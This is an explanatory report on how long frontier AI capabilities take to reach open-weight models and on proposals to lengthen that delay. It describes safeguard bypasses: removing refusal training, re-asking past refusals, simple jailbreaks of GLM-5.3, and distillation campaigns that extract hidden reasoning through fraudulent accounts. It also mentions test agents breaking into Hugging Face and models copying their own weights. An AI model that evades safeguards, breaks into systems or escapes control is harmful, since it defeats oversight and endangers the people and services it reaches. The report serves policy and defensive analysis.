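# Proposals to lengthen the delay before frontier AI capabilities reach open-weight models

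## What open weights are, and what sets how far they trail closed models

A trained AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer passes enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without asking anyone, and can change its behaviour by training it further.

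The weights of a closed model stay on servers that its developer or a cloud provider controls. People use the model through a website or an API, which lets software send requests to it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai.

"Open-weight" is a weaker label than "open source". Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in its September 2026 survey. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, none of them came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Not everyone who downloads a model can run it, either. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up lists 64 or more specialised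 chips.

Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have generally been closed, and open-weight models have reached similar abilities some months later. The delay is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Some people in government and the AI industry want to lengthen it. Their proposals include limiting training on closed models' outputs, refusing access to firms that rival states control, protecting weights better against theft, controlling exports of computing power, and requiring waiting periods or licences before developers publish weights. Open-source advocates have campaigned against such restrictions.

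### Why nobody can take published weights back

The proposals concern timing because a developer has little control over a model after publishing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The provider of a closed model can monitor requests, run classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content), ban users, repair a safeguard when someone finds a way round it, and withdraw the model. These measures all depend on requests passing through the provider's servers, so none of them works on copies that people run on their own machines.

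One kind of safeguard is built into the weights, because developers train models to decline harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can train this behavior out, often easily, as AISI notes. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, and the evaluators got past the refusals by asking again. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software.

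Many users like open weights because of this same loss of control. The benefits AISI lists include private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, and a model to build on that no provider can change or retire.

### Catch-up time and holding time

The delay has two parts. Catch-up time is how long a follower takes to build a model of comparable ability. Holding time is how long the follower then waits before publishing the model's weights.

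Kimi K3's lag behind closed models can be roughly divided into the time Moonshot took to catch up and the time it held back the weights. Moonshot released the model to users on 16 July 2026 and announced the weights for 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts K3 as 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out. If Moonshot kept to its date, the 95 days began on 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Outsiders could then first use K3 after 84 days and download it 11 days later. Moonshot must have finished the model some time before 16 July, so it held the weights for longer than 11 days and caught up in fewer than 84, but outsiders can't tell exactly when it finished.

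Holding time seems to be growing without any rule to require it. The analyst firm RedMonk found in September 2026 that the wait between a model's announcement and the release of its weights had lengthened overall, and that the reasons had shifted from safety review towards commercial judgement, as the Japanese outlet @IT reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, took 96 days over Llama 3.1, and never published those of the model it called Behemoth. (An announcement can come before training ends, so a wait like Llama 3.1's may include some catch-up time.)

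The delay before a capability reaches open weights ends as soon as one developer publishes a model that has it. By Raschka's count, on 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, matched the closed frontier of 177 days earlier, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched that of 93 days earlier. The worldwide delay was therefore 93 days. Amazon could have withheld Ergo for another half-year without changing that figure, whereas withholding K3.1 Pro would have lengthened it.

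How far open models trail closed ones depends mainly on how soon a follower catches up and whether it chooses to publish its weights, because the leading closed laboratories do not publish their best models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. On the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, the open model scores 140.8 and the closed one 150.0, a larger gap than the average between open and closed leaders. Meta, once the main American publisher of large open models, kept its newer Muse Spark closed. Chinese firms don't always publish their weights either. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through an API.

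### How a capability gets from one to the other

A capability can reach open weights by four routes. A follower can develop it independently, with its own researchers, data and chips. The follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Somebody can steal or leak a closed model's weights. Or a frontier developer can publish its own model's weights. A firm may combine these routes, for example by doing most of its own research and also distilling.

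A developer following the leader can build a similarly capable model of its own with less compute than the leader used. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, while GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly eleven times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index. Epoch marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from better methods and how much from learning from stronger models.

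Most of the proposed measures act on catch-up time. Limits on distillation and refusal of access to firms controlled by rival states deprive a follower of a stronger model to learn from. Export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods or technology go abroad, reduce the chips it can train on. Protection against theft adds nothing to the time an honest follower needs, but it keeps a thief from cutting catch-up time to almost nothing. Waiting periods, licences and defender-first windows, in which selected defenders use a model before its general release, act on holding time.

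### How long the delay is

Anthropic released the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days later, on 4 November. Raschka finds the two about equal on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale built for comparing models over time. Other large open releases on his list trailed closed models by between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024) and 175 days (Ergo, in December 2026).

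In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May, up from about three months for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, they took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. Because scores on the index carry a margin of error, they counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of re-samplings of the benchmark data. If they had required the open model's central score to be higher, the average gap would have been six months.

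AISI, which tested only cyber abilities, estimated in July 2026 that the gap was four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured on models from January to September 2025. One test was a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other had models break into simulated company networks and move through them unaided. The main network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open models did worse on the long attacks, but AISI gives that result less weight because it comes from few networks.

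The US government's CAISI estimated a longer lag for general ability, judging in a May 2026 evaluation that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It used a method from school testing that gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The method assumes that the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI then found the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields, including mathematics, cyber and software engineering.

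Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* projects that chip shortages and tighter defences against distillation might leave Chinese developers with a nine-month lag.

### Why the figures disagree

Many people tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on 16 June 2026, and their estimates of how far it trailed closed models ranged from two months to almost seven.

| Who compared | On what | Closed model it matched | Months behind |
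|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai itself | Coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | All fields together | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

(The 3.4 months come from a public tracker by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*)

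Some of this spread is real, because models are better at some things than others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. The most striking case is Kimi K3, which placed close to the top of general rankings. When it arrived, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took it as a sign that the six- to twelve-month lead American officials had counted on might be gone. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 never managed to run code of its choosing in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser. The best closed models succeeded in an average of 20 of the 41.

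The choice of benchmark accounts for more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with closed models about two months old, while CAISI estimated a gap of eight months for the same model. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results and included some that are not public. Developers can aim their training at public tests, intentionally or not. *How far behind are open models*, by the people who run WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI accepts that its own four-month estimate may be too low for this reason. The shortest estimates, which come from developers and public leaderboards, are therefore the least trustworthy as measures of what a model can do on work it has not seen before.

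The delay also depends on how and when it is measured. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind closed models, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier WeirdML analysis, found that the same model matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. Besides using different benchmarks, the two measure different things. Raschka takes the open model's score on release day and finds when a closed model first reached it, while the WeirdML analysis measures how long it took an open model to match GPT-4. Open models improve in jumps, so an ability just beyond the latest open release may go unmatched for a long time, until the next release surpasses it and lands much closer to the frontier. Release-day figures therefore show the delay at its shortest. It then grows by a day each day until the next open model near the frontier is released, which is how Kimi K3.1 Pro went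 from 64 days behind to 93 without any change in the model.

The measured delay also depends on when counting starts. All these measurements start at a closed model's release, because outsiders can see that date, but laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka points out. Counting from first internal use would lengthen the delay by the weeks or months the laboratory kept the model to itself. The published figures therefore include the time an open-weight developer holds its model before release, but not the time the closed laboratory holds its own. This is probably the right measure for a defender who wants to know how long there is to prepare, because preparation can't begin until the defender has access to the closed model. It is a biased estimate of the gap in skill between laboratories, and nobody outside them has the dates needed to correct it.

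## The case for making the delay longer

The argument for a longer delay has four premises:

1. Some capabilities do serious harm if anyone can use them without oversight.
2. Nobody can undo the publication of weights.
3. Defenders can use the time before publication to find and fix weaknesses.
4. Governments or companies can lengthen that time at an acceptable cost.

Whether publishing weights can be undone is mostly a technical question, and developers who publish them also accept that it can't. Whether a particular capability is dangerous, and whether defenders can do much with a few more months, are empirical questions with different answers in hacking and in biology. How large the downsides of a delay would be is partly an empirical question too, but how much is acceptable is a judgement.

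### Which capabilities are dangerous

Most abilities that spread from closed to open models are not dangerous in themselves. DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, but the legal and security outlet Lawfare wrote that this posed little specific risk because DeepSeek had reproduced general reasoning skills. Advocates of delay worry about narrower abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, described them in March 2024 in response to a request for comments on open weights from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. MIRI (2024) put help with biological, chemical and similar weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure first among near-term dangers. In the longer term, it feared that people would lose control of models able to copy their own weights elsewhere. It thought the models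 of that time probably posed no catastrophic risk.

A developer can test this premise on its own model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. OpenAI's researchers trained the model further to make it as dangerous as they could, using hacking contests and tasks related to creating biological threats, the latter with web browsing allowed. Even then it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk, so the premise did not hold for gpt-oss by OpenAI's own scale.

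Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. MIRI noted that new prompting methods, supporting software and further training often bring out abilities after release that the developer never found, and that no method can rule them out. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, concede that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they don't count this as evidence of safety, because the models keep getting more capable. That seems right about future models, but years without a catastrophe are at least some evidence that the models already published are safe.

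### Why irreversibility matters

Irreversibility is a reason to wait only when the developer is unsure what the model can do and might be making a mistake, since publishing a harmless model is irreversible too. MIRI therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, who should publish only when confident that the weights will not cause significant harm. Thinking Machines, an American open-weight developer, accepts much of this argument in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company, which had just released its Inkling models, grants that open models carry real misuse risks and that release is final, and it proposes to release in stages.

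Better techniques might weaken this premise. Researchers are trying to train models that resist tampering, or to remove dangerous knowledge while leaving the rest intact. If either worked reliably, developers could publish most of a model's abilities immediately and hold back only the dangerous ones. Özcan and colleagues describe these methods as early-stage.

### What defenders can do with the time

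Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the delay exists. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on computing power to train it. As chips and algorithms improve, the same performance costs less (the access effect) and the same money buys more performance (the performance effect). If everyone benefits equally from the improvements, the biggest spenders reach each new ability first and have stronger models by the time others reach it.

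Pilz and colleagues call the interval before a harmful capability reaches malicious or irresponsible people a critical period. They want governments to make the leading developers share information and assess the risks during this period. These developers can also use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

This works less well in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. A software company can often patch a flaw in days or weeks, so a few extra months could make a large difference. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. A few extra months would still help by postponing the danger, but they would cover only a small part of the time defenders need. In biology, the argument therefore supports a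 wait of years, or no publication at all, more than a modest extension.

The delay has also turned out shorter than some early advocates expected. In 2024, MIRI compared GPT-3.5 with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model of similar ability, and inferred that open models might trail by about two years. Recent estimates range from about four to eight months.

### What a delay costs

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan dispute the premise about cost in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agree that AI poses misuse risks, but argue that because rivals can match the frontier within months, a government that seriously meant to stop the spread would have to license releases and restrict even API access, and would need more such powers as models improved. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection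 agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium provided a physical bottleneck that AI lacks. Their objection is strongest against attempts to stop the spread permanently. They call milder measures, such as voluntary testing before release, relatively modest and say these could give defenders time to prepare.

A delay also has a downside for defenders. MIRI conceded that outside researchers need access to weights to study how models work and how to make them safer. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to frontier models that were capable enough, according to a software executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. A longer delay would help defenders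 only if they could use the closed models in the meantime.

The premises combine into a rough test. Let *q* be the chance that a model has a dangerous ability, *H* the harm such a model would do if published now, *r* the share of that harm that waiting would prevent, and *C* the benefit that users of the weights would lose by waiting. Waiting is worth it when *q* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. MIRI wrote in 2024 that nobody had a rigorous way to weigh the benefits and downsides of publishing weights. Most of the disagreement is about the values of these four quantities.

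### Two motives for the same measures

Some people support these measures to protect the public from misuse, some to keep the United States ahead of China, and many for both reasons. The two motives often lead to the same policies because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A measure that slows a Chinese laboratory delays access to strong models for both the Chinese state and everyone who would have downloaded that laboratory's weights.

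Worries about misuse and worries about China can lead to different conclusions when an American company wants to publish a model as good as the best closed ones. The developer's nationality doesn't matter to someone worried about misuse, since a criminal can download American weights as easily as Chinese ones. Someone worried about China may want the model out quickly. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, calls for the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, arguing that it would otherwise cede the worldwide ecosystem to China. But worry about China can also be a reason not to publish. MIRI warned that foreign militaries and oppressive governments could build on what American developers publish.

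A powerful Chinese model that stayed secret might end the American lead, but it wouldn't shorten the delay, and criminals couldn't download it.

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Chip controls may limit who can build the huge computing clusters needed for frontier training, but they can't stop someone with eight chips in a basement from running a model that already exists. Toner also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on what American chip controls were for. Without an agreed goal, it is hard to say whether a measure has worked. Controls that kept Chinese laboratories a year behind would satisfy someone who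 wanted an American lead, even if an American company then published a frontier model's weights and cut the delay to nothing.

### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has both motives and ranks them. He set out his position on 27 July 2026, eleven days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and many technology companies, though not Anthropic, had signed a letter defending open weights. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that some critics, including the former White House AI czar David Sacks, said Anthropic was lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors.

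In the statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He thought banning American companies from using open-weight models would not reach the people it was aimed at, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his goal.

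His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress people. He wrote that this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to these risks.

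The first of Amodei's three requests was to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. If this worked, it would lengthen the delay by slowing the laboratories that publish the strongest open weights. MIRI cited an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves about every eight months. By that estimate, halving a laboratory's computing power would put it roughly eight months further behind if it had no other help. But laboratories do seem to have other help. If Epoch AI's speculative figures are right, Kimi K2.5 had about an eleventh of GPT-5's computing power and should have trailed it by about 28 months, but it trailed by less than six.

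He attributes part of this to distillation, and his second request was for action against industrial-scale distillation. He wrote that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Stopping it would also lengthen catch-up time, by an amount that depends on how much the followers rely on it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping it, since distilled models compete with its own.

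The third request is mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. This might not lengthen the delay. If tests took every developer two weeks, closed and open models would both come out two weeks later and the delay would stay the same. It would grow if open-weight models took longer to pass, or failed and stayed unpublished. Amodei wants to use the tests to find out whether open weights add risk and whether developers can reduce it. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. It's unclear how willing China would be while the United States was also trying to cut off its chip supply.

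### Releasing in tiers

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that how openly a developer releases a model should depend on how safe the developer can show it to be. Most models could stay fully open. If a frontier model crosses a danger threshold but is valuable to science, the developer could let vetted researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank vet their users. Others could work with the model in a closed environment without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe to publish.

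The proposal sets conditions for publication rather than a fixed delay, so a model might be published immediately or never. One weakness is that any vetted researcher with a copy of the model could leak it. MIRI listed Meta's LLaMA-1 among the models whose weights had become public without the developer's consent.

DeepSeek has adopted its own tiers, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia. It can publish a model that trails the best open-weight models in a dangerous field after ordinary checks. A model that matches or beats those but still trails the best closed models needs further assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. If a model matches or beats the leading closed models in even one dangerous field, DeepSeek must show an adequate margin of safety. If it cannot, it may postpone the release, limit the model's abilities or substitute another version. Because the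 tiers compare a model with its competitors, a dangerous model could fall in the lowest tier if others had already published more dangerous ones.

### Using the delay to adapt

Toner accepts that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that society isn't ready. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to prevent its spread indefinitely. Once somebody has built AI with a given ability, the cost of reproducing that ability falls fast. She estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. A regime that tried to hold back a fixed ability would have to monitor more and more people and would still become less effective.

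She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. A year earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had also argued for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, because its spread gets harder to control as more developers appear.

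Toner favours limited, targeted efforts to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and thinks the present lag is valuable. She also proposes better forecasting, which would let defenders start preparing earlier without delaying the release of weights.

Advocates of delay can reply that adaptation in some fields takes far longer than the present gap allows. Amodei fears that capable models could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent catastrophic attacks. Her position is therefore fairly close to that of people who want another year or two of delay. They differ more over how to divide money and political effort between extending the delay and preparing for its end.

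Extra months would help only if governments and companies used them. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have done too little so far, partly because so many agencies, legislators and companies have to act together. They argue that it is easier for a president to restrict a few AI companies than for a government to improve security in schools, hospitals and power grids.

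## Stopping rivals from training on a closed model's outputs

Amodei's second request was for action against industrial-scale distillation. All the leading laboratories use distillation, so the proposed measures target only competitors that train on a closed model's answers without the provider's permission.

### How distillation works

A developer training a weaker model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher) starts with a large set of prompts, often variations on one kind of task, such as fixing bugs in a program. The developer sends them to the teacher, saves the answers, discards the bad ones, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. If *x* is a prompt and *y* the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce the average of −log p_θ(*y* | *x*) over the remaining pairs, where p_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student would write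 exactly *y*. The average falls as the student becomes more likely to give the teacher's answers.

Distillation used to mean something narrower. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, explains the original method in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In the version Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student model learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible output. An API doesn't return enough information to do this. Lambert thinks a better name for today's practice is training on synthetic data, meaning data that a model wrote.

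A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks by trial and error and gets rewards for success. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), some laboratories had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and some prompts were meant to collect tens of thousands of new practice tasks.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is more useful than the final answers for training another model. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model almost nothing about how to find it. The reasoning shows how the teacher model divided the problem up, what it tried and where it corrected itself. Closed laboratories therefore tend to hide the full reasoning and show users a summary. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for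 Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* that when OpenAI did this with its first reasoning model in September 2024, it said one purpose was to keep a competitive advantage. Google at first let users see Gemini's reasoning and then hid it, which Lambert attributes to fear of distillation.

Ordinary distillation uses the same technique as the unauthorised kind. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Lambert calls synthetic data arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models from day to day, and the Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU hours to generate it. Distillation is unauthorised when the provider's terms forbid it, and distillers often use false accounts to evade those terms. For years, providers have banned the use of outputs to build competing models. Academics and small open-model developers worried about these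 terms in 2022 and 2023, but Lambert knows of no action against either group.

Unauthorised distillation is also different from stealing a model. The research institute LawAI points out that the distiller never obtains the weights or the source code and sees only what goes in and what comes out. Some people in the industry defend the practice itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it an important principle of the open-source ecosystem and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*

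### The alleged campaigns

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and said the labs had bought access through resellers. Most of the traffic concerned coding, the use of software tools, and reasoning.

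Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the laboratories through network addresses, payment methods and other details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba. In its September threat report, which Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba held more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, about nine times the February total for all three laboratories. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the accounts shared one fixed prompt for drawing out Claude's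 reasoning, which let Anthropic treat them as a single campaign.

The September report also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending their own customers' conversations to Claude and training on the replies. Anthropic said Moonshot showed Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi, but said it didn't know whether Moonshot had told them about this.

OpenAI made its own accusation that month, saying that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). OpenAI wasn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group, and said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

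| Accused | Accuser and date | Period | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February 2026 | Before late February | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, February 2026 | Before late February | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February 2026 | Before late February | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September 2026 | May to July | Over 151 million exchanges |
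| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September 2026 | 14 days in July | Over 12 million exchanges |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, September 2026 | Ten days | Almost 300,000 relayed customer requests |
| People linked to Moonshot | OpenAI, September 2026 | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users |

The companies' logs are private, so outsiders can't check these figures. But on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese firms, including all four in the table, of systematically mining American frontier models since 2024.

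In July, Moonshot denied that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it was still too soon to know if Moonshot had used OpenAI's models in this way. The campaign that OpenAI later described doesn't establish whether K3 was distilled from them. It began at low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, but K3 was already available to users on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* Most of what the operators collected would have come too late for K3, though a later model could have used it.

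Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and elsewhere looked for traces of distillation in the model itself. They gave open-weight models the first few words of a closed model's reasoning and compared how each continued. On certain prompts, K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Thinking Machines' Inkling did not resemble Claude in this way. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". A general tendency of models to reason alike would not easily explain why K3 differed from the other two, but K3 might have picked up the style from closed-model outputs that other people had posted online.

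The accusation against Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, matters most to people worried about misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported on Anthropic's behalf that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it knew of with this ability, only five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

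Two weeks later, Anthropic said that Zhipu had tried to distil capabilities from Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

It's unclear how much of GLM-5.3's skill at hacking came from Claude. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions only one distillation case that involved a Mythos-class model or its sibling, Fable. But a student model can learn skills that help with attacks without seeing any attacks. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may also become better at offence. Refusing dangerous requests therefore doesn't stop a dangerous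 ability from spreading.

### What the closed laboratories do about it

Anthropic described its newer defences on 12 October 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* groups them into three kinds.

Providers of closed models often send the user's computer an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the computer returns with the next request so that the provider doesn't have to store it. Some controls limit the use of that copy in other accounts, which makes it less useful to anyone collecting reasoning in bulk.

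Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the company's safeguards against dangerous requests, in which a program that uses very little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one, which examines both the user's messages and Claude's replies. Together they add about 1% to compute use. The distillation classifier probably divides the work similarly, since running the stronger check on everything would take much more compute.

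Finally, Anthropic bans persistent offenders, caps their usage, and charges them for blocked queries, which makes repeated failed attempts expensive. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that these methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This is the company's own estimate, and it covers only the extraction that Anthropic detects or infers. The range is also wide, since a 90% cut lets through ten times as much data as a 99% cut.

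Lambert's figures can be used to estimate how much might be left. He guessed in February that each exchange with Claude held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so Moonshot and MiniMax together had collected 150 to 400 billion. At the same rate, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. A 90% cut would leave about 150 to 380 billion, close to what Lambert thought Moonshot and MiniMax had taken, which he said could meaningfully improve a model. A 99% cut would leave 15 to 38 billion, roughly the size of the 20-billion-token set the Olmo 3 team used for one stage of training. So a large campaign might still be worth running after a cut at the lower end of Anthropic's range.

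OpenAI published comparable measures on 20 November. It trains its models to recognise extraction attempts and to keep their reasoning private while still explaining their answers to ordinary questions. Classifiers check users' inputs and the model's outputs, including what it passes to other software. In GPT-6.2, the reasoning can be used only in the conversation that produced it, and if someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also looks for coordinated campaigns and acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

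OpenAI tested the new safeguards with automated attacks from six models that adapted to the system's responses. The attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself. The results are success rates rather than amounts of data, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 90 to 99%.

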